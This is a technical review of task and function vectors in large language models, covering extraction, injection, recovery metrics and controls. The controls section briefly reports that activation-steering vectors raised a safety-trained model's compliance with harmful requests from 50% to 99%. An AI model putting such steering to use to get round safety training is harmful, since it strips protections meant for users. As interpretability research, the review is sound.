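# Do task vectors in large language models encode tasks in a general way? Evidence from transfer across prompts, tasks and models

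## What a task representation is and what would make it general-purpose

A large language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. They have known since 2023 that a single vector, copied from the model's internal activity while it reads the examples, will often make the same model do the task without them. This task vector is the best-studied kind of task representation, a term for anything in a model's internal activity that carries information about the current task. It is harder to determine whether a task vector encodes its task in a general way, partly because "general" covers several claims, and some can be true when others are false.

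### From a prompt to a vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, start from the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". A capable model continues with "Yellow". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from the two complete pairs, called demonstrations, that it should give the colour of the query, Corn. A prompt with only "Corn →" is a zero-shot prompt, and it gives no more reason to answer with a colour than with a French translation.

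The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the arrow is one too), and assigns each a vector of a few thousand numbers. It then revises these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the revision at the last token as

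$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head in layer $\ell$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token by itself. Attention heads move information between tokens, and in these models they only look backwards, so the hidden state at the final arrow can draw on everything before it. Every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and experimenters can add something of their own to the same sum. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

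Call the demonstrations $S$, the query $x$ and the model's output $T([S, x])$. In principle $T$ could be any function of the whole prompt. The model might compare Corn with each fruit in turn and adapt the answer of the nearest one, without ever forming anything like a rule. Hendel and colleagues proposed something much more restrictive:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))$$

Here $A$ compresses the demonstrations into a vector, and $f$ applies that vector to the query. The idea comes from learning theory. A linear classifier has a fixed form, $\theta \cdot x$, and learning only sets the coefficients $\theta$. On this hypothesis, the early layers compute $\theta$ at the final arrow, and the later layers use it.

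The formula requires $A$ to ignore the query and $f$ not to go back to the demonstrations, but the architecture guarantees neither. The final arrow comes after Corn, so attention heads there can read Corn from the first layer on, and the heads in every later layer can still read Red and Green from the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues therefore had to force the separation by computing the vector with a dummy query (Plum) and putting it into a run that contained no demonstrations. The models kept roughly 80–90% of their usual accuracy on simple tasks with one-token answers.

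Not all later methods exclude the query from the task vector. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) defines the vector as a function of both the query and the demonstrations, and its method, the Linear Task Vector, computes a new vector for each query. This may well improve accuracy, but it also makes a good score weaker evidence that a single vector represents the task.

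A statistical definition makes the demand for independence more exact. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, treat the task as a hidden variable $z$ behind the text and define the vector for task $k$ as

$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \left( \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t \right)$$

A task vector can be defined as the average hidden state under task $k$ minus the average over all tasks, $\mu_t$, once the context is long. This definition captures what the model does only if the hidden state is roughly the sum of the overall mean, a part for the task and a part for the current token, with almost no interaction between task and token. Yan and colleagues measured that interaction in small transformers they trained. On sequences of dice rolls, it made up at most 1.3% of the variance that task and token explain. On Markov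 chains, where each symbol depends on the one before, it was negligible in the early layers but reached 51% in the last. So even in a toy model, how cleanly task and input separate can depend on the layer.

Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" for the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term because their motivation was similar, but they used it for a pattern of activity during a single run. Results about moving one kind of task vector between models do not carry over to the other. Yan and colleagues sensibly reserve "task vector" for activations, so the older kind can be called a "weight-space task vector".

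### Four claims in one phrase

To call a task vector a general-purpose encoding is to claim at least the following:

1. The vector suffices to induce the task in the model it came from.
2. It is the same however someone presents the task.
3. A single vector can carry most kinds of task.
4. It works in other models.

Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of the next, but each can hold when the next does not.

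A task vector can be enough to make a model perform a task and still differ with how the task is presented. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted vectors from Google's Gemma 3 models, using some prompts that asked only for an antonym and others in which the antonym was the first of several tasks. Both kinds of vector made the model produce antonyms, although in the largest model they formed close but distinguishable clusters. Part of the gap may come from the vocabulary of the later tasks. The same issue is sharper when comparing written instructions with examples, since "give the opposite" and three worked pairs specify one task in very different ways. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method for building function vectors to instructions.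 Function vectors are task vectors made by summing the average outputs of the few attention heads with the largest causal effect on the task. "The same" can also have a weaker sense, in which a vector from one format only has to work in another, and two quite different vectors can both pass that test.

In this weaker sense, a method can work well across formats but only for a limited range of tasks. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, transferred vectors between eight prompt templates per task. On the Gemma-2-9B models, the vector for forming plurals reached an accuracy of at least 0.994 on templates other than its own. The vector for spelling a word backwards averaged no more than 0.393 on any of six models, even on its own templates. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, report that on Llama-7B a vector for converting lowercase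 letters to uppercase scored 0.91, and one for the reverse scored 0.99. When the demonstrations mixed the two tasks (a → A, B → b), so that the right answer depended on the case of the input, the vector scored 0.55, close to chance. The model scored 1.00 with the demonstrations in the prompt.

A vector that could encode every task in its own model might still be useless in another. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and one in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so they cannot be added together. Mistral-7B also uses 4,096, but nothing in separate training runs makes the same coordinate mean the same thing in both models. Transfer between such models needs a fitted function, called an alignment map. For example, *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) trains a linear projector on a small set of correct final answers so that a large model's vector can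 help a smaller one. Because the map is itself trained, it may account for some of the transfer's success.

The four claims also don't strictly build on one another. A vector for one easy task could transfer to another model even if most tasks had no usable vector. Whether a vector "suffices" also depends on the range of inputs. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) counts a representation as systematic only if a vector executes the task on arbitrary input. A colour vector that works for fruit would not qualify if it fails for fire engines.

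### Selecting a procedure or specifying it

There have been two accounts of what the vector does from the start. In the trigger account, the vector only selects a procedure that the model already has. Todd and colleagues take this view, writing that a function vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure", much as a program can pass a reference to a function without passing its code. In the encoding account, the vector specifies the content of the task. Hendel and colleagues lean this way when they write that it "essentially represents the mapping/rule" in the demonstrations, the way coefficients specify a linear classifier.

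The fruit prompt cannot distinguish between these readings. Any model that answers "Yellow" learned the colour of corn in training, so the vector only needs to indicate that the task is about colour. Nadaf found that vectors worked best on tasks where the model already did fairly well without help (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across models) and concluded that they "redirect existing capabilities". This fits the trigger reading, but all twelve tasks in the study were familiar.

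The accounts make different predictions about a task the model has never learned. If the vector is a trigger, it has no learned task to select, so injecting it (adding it to a hidden state, or overwriting the state with it) should fail or trigger the nearest familiar task. If the vector encodes the task, injection should work, because the vector contains the task content. Linear regression is the clearest case. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained from scratch to predict $y = w^T x$, where the weights $w$ can be inferred only from the demonstrations. A vector that replaces the demonstrations must therefore contain something close to $w$. Task vectors emerge in these models, given suitable input formats and enough capacity, though they are noisy. This shows that a transformer can hold task content in one vector, but not that large language models do so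 for tasks in ordinary language.

It is hard to find a task that is really new to a large model. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated task recognition from task learning in models of the GPT-3 generation by changing the labels in the demonstrations. With random labels, a model can only recognise a familiar task, and accuracy stayed flat as models grew. When the labels were arbitrary symbols, which force a model to learn a new mapping, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might still map the symbols back to concepts it already had, which would be a more elaborate form of recognition.

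Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, scrambled the inputs instead. In one condition, a fixed cipher replaced every "school" with "apple", for example. In the control, the replacement changed at random each time, which left nothing to decipher. With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B classified scrambled Amazon reviews correctly 72.3% of the time under the fixed cipher and 64.7% under the random one. Accuracy was higher under the fixed cipher in 13 of 16 pairings of model and dataset, by at most 9.5 points. So models do some learning beyond recognizing tasks they already know. But the demonstrations stayed in the prompt throughout, and a model can learn something from its prompt that no single extracted vector captures.

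There is some reason to suspect that some task vectors act more like triggers than encodings of the task. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced task recognition and task learning to largely different attention heads. Recognition heads push the hidden state towards the region of the candidate labels (positive and negative, for a film review), and learning heads turn it within that region towards the correct label. Zero-shot prompts fail mainly because they lack the push towards the label region. On this account, the output of recognition heads makes a good task vector because it supplies that push.

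Yan and colleagues found both mechanisms inside one small network. For tasks common in training, the hidden state was a weighted mix of learned task vectors, with weights that tracked the Bayesian probability of each task given the context. Information about unseen tasks lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors. In the dice experiment, suppressing the task-vector directions removed more than 100% of the benefit of context on common tasks and 12% on unseen ones. Suppressing the other directions removed 96% of the benefit on unseen tasks and 4% on common ones. They saw similar geometry in pretrained language models but did not intervene there. If the finding holds up, a vector averaged from familiar tasks could miss the component that handles new ones.

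The most instructive borderline case is false arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models prompts such as 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?, and all six answered 7 more often as they saw more examples. In Gemma-2 (9B), several attention heads each contributed a different piece of the "+1": one raised the correct digit, another lowered the digit before it, and another favoured every larger digit. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of nine such heads to a prompt that repeats numbers (2=2, 3=?), the model shifted towards 4. The task is almost certainly rare in training data, which counts against the explanation that the examples simply trigger a procedure the model already knows. But adding one is a very familiar operation, and triggering "add one" after ordinary addition would produce the same answers. A decisive test needs a mapping that the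 model can't produce by combining procedures it already knows.

### Decoding a task and inducing it

Researchers support the claim that a hidden state represents a task in two ways. One is to train a classifier, known as a probe, to identify the task from the hidden state. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so its success shows a correlation but not whether the model uses the information. The probe may even have memorised its training data, so Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. The other way is to inject the vector and observe what the model does. Todd and colleagues took this approach because they wanted "causal features rather than just correlations". Harding's philosophical criteria for representation similarly require that the system use the information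 to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses these criteria and replies that tying every attribution of representation to a particular task loses generality.

Probing can suggest that a task representation is present at many tokens where injecting the hidden state does not induce the task. Li and colleagues could tell with a probe which of 14 tasks a Gemma 3 model was doing from the hidden state of almost any token after the first full example, and accuracy stayed high among tasks with a shared vocabulary. When they injected those hidden states into zero-shot prompts, most did not induce the task. Only the state at the colon just before the answer did so reliably.

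Nadaf found the opposite mismatch in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, where injection worked even though the logit lens could not recover the correct answer at any layer. The logit lens applies the model's own output stage to an intermediate hidden state. A more flexible probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. Both methods tested for the answer to the query, not the identity of the task.

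Successful injection shows that a vector can produce the behaviour, but the model may ordinarily produce it in another way. Nadaf cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which steering acted through "dormant pathways". Testing whether a model normally relies on a representation requires disrupting it while the demonstrations are still in the prompt. Ye and colleagues did this with six of the heads they studied, replacing the heads' outputs with those they produce during ordinary addition. Accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to zero, and the model went back to answering 6.

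## Extracting a task vector and testing it in the same model

The claim that a task vector is enough to make the model it came from perform the task rests mainly on two experiments from 2023. Hendel and colleagues copied a single hidden state in full, while Todd and colleagues built a vector from the outputs of a few attention heads. Most later methods are variants of one of these, and seemingly minor procedural details can change the score by tens of points.

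### Copying one hidden state

The method of Hendel and colleagues takes two runs of the model:

1. Write a prompt with demonstrations, then a dummy query and an arrow: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Start a second run on the real query alone: "Corn →".
4. At layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.

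Blocking attention to the query in the first run would keep Corn out of the vector more directly than using a dummy query, but it worked poorly. Overwriting the arrow's state erases any information about Corn that it contained after the first $L$ layers, so the remaining layers have to extract that information from the query again.

Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by accuracy on a development set, a batch of queries separate from the final test. They tried 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, translating a French word or naming a country's capital. The seven models (three LLaMA, three Pythia and GPT-J) ranged from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept 80–90% of their accuracy with the vector, compared with only 10–20% in zero-shot runs.

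A figure like "80–90% kept" can overstate the vector's contribution, because some of the accuracy was there without it. When the task was to pick the first letter from a list, LLaMA 30B scored 0.96 with no help, 0.98 with the vector and 1.00 with demonstrations. The vector kept 98% of the accuracy and supplied almost none of it. The recovery fraction corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with demonstrations the vector closes:

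$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with vector} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with demonstrations} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

Averaged over the 18 tasks, LLaMA 13B scored 0.15 zero-shot, 0.79 with the vector and 0.87 with demonstrations, so the vector recovered about 90% of the gap between zero-shot and demonstrations. Recovery on single tasks varies widely. On English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 0.10, 0.26 and 0.76, a recovery of 24%. On the next-letter task, Pythia 12B scored 0.15, 0.96 and 0.76, a recovery of 133%. The next-letter vector also beat the demonstrations in all three LLaMA models, so its advantage is probably not due to chance alone.

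These runs had no demonstrations in the prompt. In ordinary in-context learning, the later layers can still use the demonstrations, so the vector might matter much less. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving a model demonstrations of one task and injecting the vector of another. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the right "-ing" form 95% of the time. It gave the answer for the vector's task 77% of the time when the vector was for uppercase letters and the demonstrations were for the next letter, and 78% of the time when the vector was for the first item of a list and the demonstrations were for the last item. The "-ing" result is the most convincing, since all seven models scored zero on that task without help.

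They concluded that the model relies mainly on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations. I would conclude only that the later layers follow the vector when it conflicts with the demonstrations. Overwriting also deletes the state that the model had built for the demonstrated task, so the test somewhat favors the vector.

The vector also depends only moderately on the particular prompt. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, changing the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

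### Adding up the attention heads that matter

Todd and colleagues first tried a similar method. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of 28 in a zero-shot run of GPT-J. The model then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they searched GPT-J's 448 attention heads for those that bring task information to the last token.

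For each task $t$, they collected 100 prompts $P_t$ with ten demonstrations each, keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then averaged the output of every head at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Next they needed to know which heads matter. They wrote 25 corrupted prompts $\tilde p$ per task by shuffling the labels, so that an antonym prompt might contain "hot → short, tall → cold". Such a prompt has the right format and the right sort of words, but the pairs no longer demonstrate the task. They ran the model on each corrupted prompt twice, once as it was and once with a single head's output replaced by its average from the good prompts. The change in the probability of the correct answer $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect:

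$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If the corrupted prompt leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.10, and restoring one head raises it to 0.16, that head's effect on that prompt is 0.06. Averaging over the corrupted prompts and then over all tasks gives the average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\right]$$

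where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. For GPT-J, the outer average covered 18 tasks, all of which the model could do better from demonstrations than by always guessing the commonest answer. The heads with the highest average effect form the set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues used the same set of heads for every task, and only the averages changed. The set had 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and in GPT-NeoX, and 100 in Llama 2 70B, roughly 2–3% of each model's heads. They added the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model's layers.

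They reported results on six main tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. The recovery fractions below are calculated from the reported accuracies. For the shuffled-label rows, the formula uses the corrupted prompt instead of the zero-shot prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Without vector | With function vector | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Zero-shot | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% |
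| GPT-J | Shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% | 85% |
| GPT-NeoX | Zero-shot | 6.7% | 57.1% | 54% |
| GPT-NeoX | Shuffled labels | 32.5% | 90.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | Zero-shot | 8.2% | 83.8% | 82% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% | 93% |

The score with demonstrations is missing from the table because it is 100% by construction. Todd and colleagues tested the vector only on queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten demonstrations. For GPT-J on zero-shot prompts, the calculation is therefore

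$$R = \frac{57.5 - 5.5}{100 - 5.5} = \frac{52.0}{94.5} \approx 55\%$$

and for Llama 2 70B it is 75.6 / 91.8, or about 82%.

In GPT-J, the same function vector recovers 55% of the gap on a query without examples and 85% after mismatched examples. Mismatched examples show the format and the kind of word that should come next, but not the mapping. The function vector seems to lack some of the information they provide, at least in the smaller models.

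### What the filter does to the numbers

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 queries correctly with demonstrations, and 345 of those 600 with the vector. The vector scores 57.5% on the filtered queries, but 34.5% on all 1,000 if it fails on the rest. The 57.5% figure is therefore much too high as a measure of the model's accuracy at the task. Todd and colleagues present it as the share of the model's ability that the vector restores, and it is a reasonable estimate of that.

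The filter also selects easier queries. Words that a model translates correctly from ten examples are likely to be common, and the vector may do worse on others. But the filter can slightly understate recovery. With ten different demonstrations, the model would probably miss a few of the queries it got right the first time, so the true ceiling is a little under 100%. The filter also removes queries that the model gets wrong with demonstrations but right with the vector, as happens in the next-letter task.

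It is unclear how much the filter matters in practice. Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test without it and found similar results, with small drops on a few tasks. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls unfiltered accuracy the fairer measure and reports noticeably lower scores for function vectors in the same model. Accuracy was 35.2% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% in one of the filtered tests, and 23.4% on English to French, compared with 44.7%. The setup also differed in other ways, including five demonstrations per prompt instead of ten, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

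Averaging over tasks obscures more than the filter does, because scores differ widely between tasks. In the filtered test, GPT-J's function vectors scored 83.2% on capitals and 19.7% on the past tense. In the unfiltered test, they scored 60.9% on matching landmarks to countries and 2.7% on matching athletes to sports. Results in newer models are just as uneven. For capitalising words, Nadaf reports an accuracy of 1.00 in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model and 0.06 in the base version of Mistral, even with the prompt template used to extract the vectors.

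A vector can also produce high accuracy while missing part of the context's effect. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) examines structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recently read sentence structure. After "Ann gave a book to Tom", for example, a model becomes more likely to use the same "to" construction. Vectors extracted from such sentences reproduced this shift. They did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect, in which priming is stronger when the prediction error is larger, meaning that the structure was more surprising.

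### A direction from inputs to outputs

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, took a third route. They did not put the demonstrations into a prompt at all. They fed each input $x_i$ and each output $y_i$ to the model separately, joined the last token's hidden states from all layers into one long vector $h$, and computed the differences $h(y_i) - h(x_i)$. The in-context vector is the first principal direction of these differences, roughly the direction along which they are largest. For a new query, they add the matching segment of it to every token at every layer, with a strength $\lambda$, and then rescale each hidden state to its original length:

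$$\tilde h_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell} + \lambda\, h^{\ell}_{\text{ICV}}$$

The resulting vector closely resembles a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Steering vectors are usually the average difference between the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts. The main tests also concerned style. When Falcon-7B had to paraphrase offensive comments, 79.8% of its outputs were toxic with no examples, 73.1% with five examples in the prompt, and 34.8% with the vector. However, the paraphrases' word overlap with the reference texts also fell, from 73.6 to 65.8.

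The vector reduces toxicity much more than the demonstrations do. This is good for detoxification but makes the vector a doubtful model of in-context learning, since a vector that reproduced the demonstrations' effect would have left toxicity near 73%. The method may also work better for style than for input-output mappings. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports near-random performance from a similar analysis of hidden states joined across all layers in small transformers trained from scratch.

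### Choices that change the score

The most important choice is the layer. Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all the models, and Todd and colleagues found that it fell to nearly zero in the last layers. Overwriting can explain late failure, since too few layers remain to process the query again. But Todd and colleagues' vector also failed late, even though they added it without erasing anything. They inferred that the vector has to set off further computation in the middle layers, because a vector that directly raised the probability of certain words should work just as well near the end. The detoxification vector fits that contrast, since adding it only at the last layer cut toxicity to 38.4%, while adding it only at a middle layer left toxicity at 78.6%.

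Some researchers choose the layer separately for each task. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) built each task's vector from 100 prompts of 60 examples each, tested it at every layer on 100 queries, and recorded the best layer for that task. This raises scores, but it makes "one vector per task" a somewhat looser claim, since the layer also varies with the task.

Whether to replace the hidden state or add to it depends on what the vector contains. A whole hidden state includes much that is common to all prompts, and adding it to another hidden state roughly doubles that shared part. This is a likely reason why adding plain averages of hidden states raised GPT-J's accuracy on zero-shot prompts to only 9.5%, while adding function vectors raised it to 57.5%. Subtracting the query's own zero-shot state first avoids the doubling, but it makes addition the same as replacement, because $h_{\text{zero}}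 + (h_{\text{demo}} - h_{\text{zero}}) = h_{\text{demo}}$. Function vectors contain only the contributions of selected attention heads, so adding them is more natural.

Researchers now commonly average the arrow's hidden state over many prompts to reduce noise from particular examples. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the result as abstract task information that does not depend on specific examples. That independence is partly an artefact of averaging, which removes whatever varies between prompts. Testing whether the model itself discards the details requires a vector from a single prompt, such as Hendel and colleagues used. Dong and colleagues also note methods that pool hidden states over several layers and several arrows, which improves the vector but makes the representation harder to locate.

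Building a function vector also requires choosing how many attention heads to include. In GPT-J, the gains levelled off at around 10 heads for most tasks, though a few tasks kept improving with more. Todd and colleagues rank the heads by testing them one at a time, so they can miss heads that matter only in combination. They also sum outputs from several layers and add the result at a single layer. They justify this on the grounds that the layers share a residual stream, in which neighbouring layers use much the same coordinates.

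### Training the vector instead of extracting it

One can also let an optimiser find the vector. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, start with a vector $\theta$, add it to the hidden state of a zero-shot query at a layer and token chosen beforehand, and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. The model's weights stay frozen. The demonstrations never appear: the optimiser sees queries and answers, and the model sees one query at a time.

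At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over seven datasets, copied hidden states scored 37.8% and function vectors 37.3%. The trained vectors scored 83.5%, more than the model scored with eight demonstrations in its prompt (just under 80%). Trained vectors did better at every layer, so the choice of layer 16 did not create the gap, though it may have widened it. They also worked in late layers, where extracted vectors fail, so late layers can use a suitable vector and the failure is due to the extracted vectors themselves.

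Saglam and colleagues trained less. They kept the average head outputs and learned only a weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ for each head, building a separate vector for each layer:

$$v^t_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\, \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The method learns one weight for each attention head, which gives 448 weights in GPT-J, compared with 4,096 parameters in a trained vector for Llama-3.1-8B. It fits the weights on prompts with shuffled labels, where the model cannot learn the task from its context. On zero-shot prompts, accuracy rose from 35.2% with function vectors to 53.5% for antonyms, and from 23.4% to 53.5% for English-to-French translation. Accuracy in matching athletes to their sports rose from 2.7% to only 16.0%. The learned weights formed no visible pattern, so they don't make it clearer which heads represent the task.

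Other methods refine an extracted vector. *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the vector much like a set of parameters in training. In the GPT-J comparison by Saglam and colleagues, this method scored 35.2% on antonyms, the same as function vectors.

If a trained vector works, then some vector at that layer can make the model do the task. If training fails too, extraction probably failed because of the model or the task, not because of a poor extraction method. But a trained vector that works doesn't necessarily show what the model represents, because training may find a vector unlike any the model produces itself.

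One result from Yang and colleagues makes me doubt that training a vector usually finds a task representation that in-context learning created. When they moved the injection from the last token of the query to the fourth, extracted vectors scored 2–3%, so demonstrations apparently leave nothing usable at that position. A vector trained for the same position scored 78.4%, so in that case at least, training did not find a representation that was already there.

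However, five training runs on the same task produced similar vectors, while vectors for different tasks mostly pointed in different directions, so training does not arrive at an arbitrary one of thousands of solutions. On a film-review task, trained vectors also moved the hidden states towards the path they follow when the model has demonstrations, by several measures. Both findings would also be true of a vector that mainly pushes the model towards the right answer words, though. The vectors for SNLI and RTE, two tasks with the labels "true" and "false", were indeed fairly similar. When Yang and colleagues tried the SNLI vector on RTE, it scored 46.2%, about what guessing between the two labels would give.

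Weighted head outputs are better evidence, because the outputs being weighted all come from the model's own activity on demonstrations. The strongest case is regression. Saglam and colleagues trained small transformers to infer a function from number pairs, then gave them prompts longer than any in training, which breaks their in-context learning. A single set of 96 weights per family of functions restored it, even for functions that were not in the training set. The weights cannot contain the coefficients of a function that was not used to train them, so the coefficients must come from the head outputs or from the prompt. This limits the evidence, because the number pairs were still in the prompt and the vector may have helped the model use them.

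A more direct test would remove the trained direction from the hidden states while the model reads ordinary demonstrations. If accuracy collapsed, the model would have been using that direction already. A drop no larger than that from removing a random direction would suggest that training had found a different way to produce the same answers.

### Minimum controls

A high score after injection is evidence of a task vector only if other explanations fail. Three controls are cheap enough that any study should include them:

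1. **A random vector of the same length.** Any large addition to a hidden state disturbs the model, and on a task with two possible answers a disturbance alone can change the score. The lengths have to match, because a small random vector would do nothing and prove nothing. Yang and colleagues match lengths when they compare a trained vector with a reconstruction of it, and check the heads that respond most to the vector against an equal number of random ones.

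2. **A vector from another task.** This catches vectors that only carry a general signal such as "answer in one word". The other task should be a close one. The SNLI vector scored 0% on film reviews and 1.3% on capitals, which makes it look highly specific, until one tries it on RTE. For a two-label task, the most informative comparison is with another task that has the same labels. Hendel and colleagues' conflicting-task test is a harder version, because the injected vector has to overcome demonstrations of something else.

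3. **Separate data for choosing the layer and the strength.** Suppose a vector's true accuracy is 50% at each of 30 layers and the test has 50 queries. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 64% by luck. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always favours the vector. Strength needs the same care. Liu and colleagues also used their vectors to make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, and the success rate went from 50% to 99% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.10 to 0.20. A trained vector needs held-out queries for the training as well, or a good score may partly reflect memorised answers.

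## Finding out what the vector contains

A vector that makes a model translate into French might contain French vocabulary or an instruction to translate, or it might be little more than a trigger. Any of these would give high accuracy after injection, so researchers have to examine the vector itself.

### Reading the vector as words

The cheapest way to do this is the logit lens, which puts the vector $v$ through the model's own output stage. That stage normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score, or logit:

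$$\text{scores}(v) = \text{Norm}(v)\, W_U$$

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the task vector to score each token, and the experimenter lists the tokens with the highest scores. Because the lens has no parameters to train, it cannot memorise answers as a probe can. However, $W_U$ is suited to the output of the last layer, while task vectors usually come from the middle of the model, where the same direction may mean something different.

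Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden states they had copied. In LLaMA 13B, the top twenty tokens for the previous-letter task included "alphabet" and "preceding", and those for French to English included "English" and "translate". These words did not appear in the prompts, so the vector seems to carry something like a description of the task. But "Mason" and "Santi" also ranked near the top for French to English, and a few apt words in twenty are hard to interpret without knowing how many an unrelated vector would produce.

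The descriptions also largely disappear in other models. In GPT-J, the vector for capitals decoded to "London", "Paris" and "Berlin", which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. For French to English, the top tokens were "other", "name" and "the" in GPT-J, and "in", "and" and "m" in Pythia 12B. Yet the French-to-English vectors raised accuracy from 0.13 to 0.66 in GPT-J and from 0.14 to 0.68 in Pythia, so a vector can evidently be effective without decoding to tokens that describe its task.

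Todd and colleagues decoded their function vectors in the same way and mostly found possible answers to the task. The past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed", and the plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector gave words that suggest reversal, such as "negate" and "destroy". The English-to-French vector was the clearest exception, giving stray symbols and fragments such as "masc" and "embr".

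### Rebuilding the vector from its words

These lists suggest a deflationary explanation, which is that the vector only primes the output vocabulary. The capitals vector might make city names more likely in general, and the country in the query would do the rest. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that decode to the same words:

1. Decode the function vector into a probability for every token.
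2. Keep only the 100 most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one.
3. Optimise a new vector until it decodes to nearly the same distribution.
4. Add the new vector to zero-shot prompts and measure accuracy.

They then repeated the procedure with all 50,000 or so tokens. If priming those words were enough, the rebuilt vectors should work about as well as the originals.

| Task (GPT-J, zero-shot) | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
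|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

With the top 100 tokens, accuracy on four of the six tasks fell to about 5%, close to GPT-J's average of 5.5% with no vector. The capitals vector kept 70% of its accuracy, and the plural vector kept half. Priming may therefore explain much of what the capitals vector does, but priming a hundred words cannot explain what the antonym vector does.

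The test is harder to pass for some tasks than for others. The dataset has 197 countries and 2,398 antonym pairs, so a hundred tokens could cover up to half of the capitals but only about 4% of the antonyms. A vector that only primed a large class of words could therefore fail the test. For English to French, hardly any of the words at the top of the list were French.

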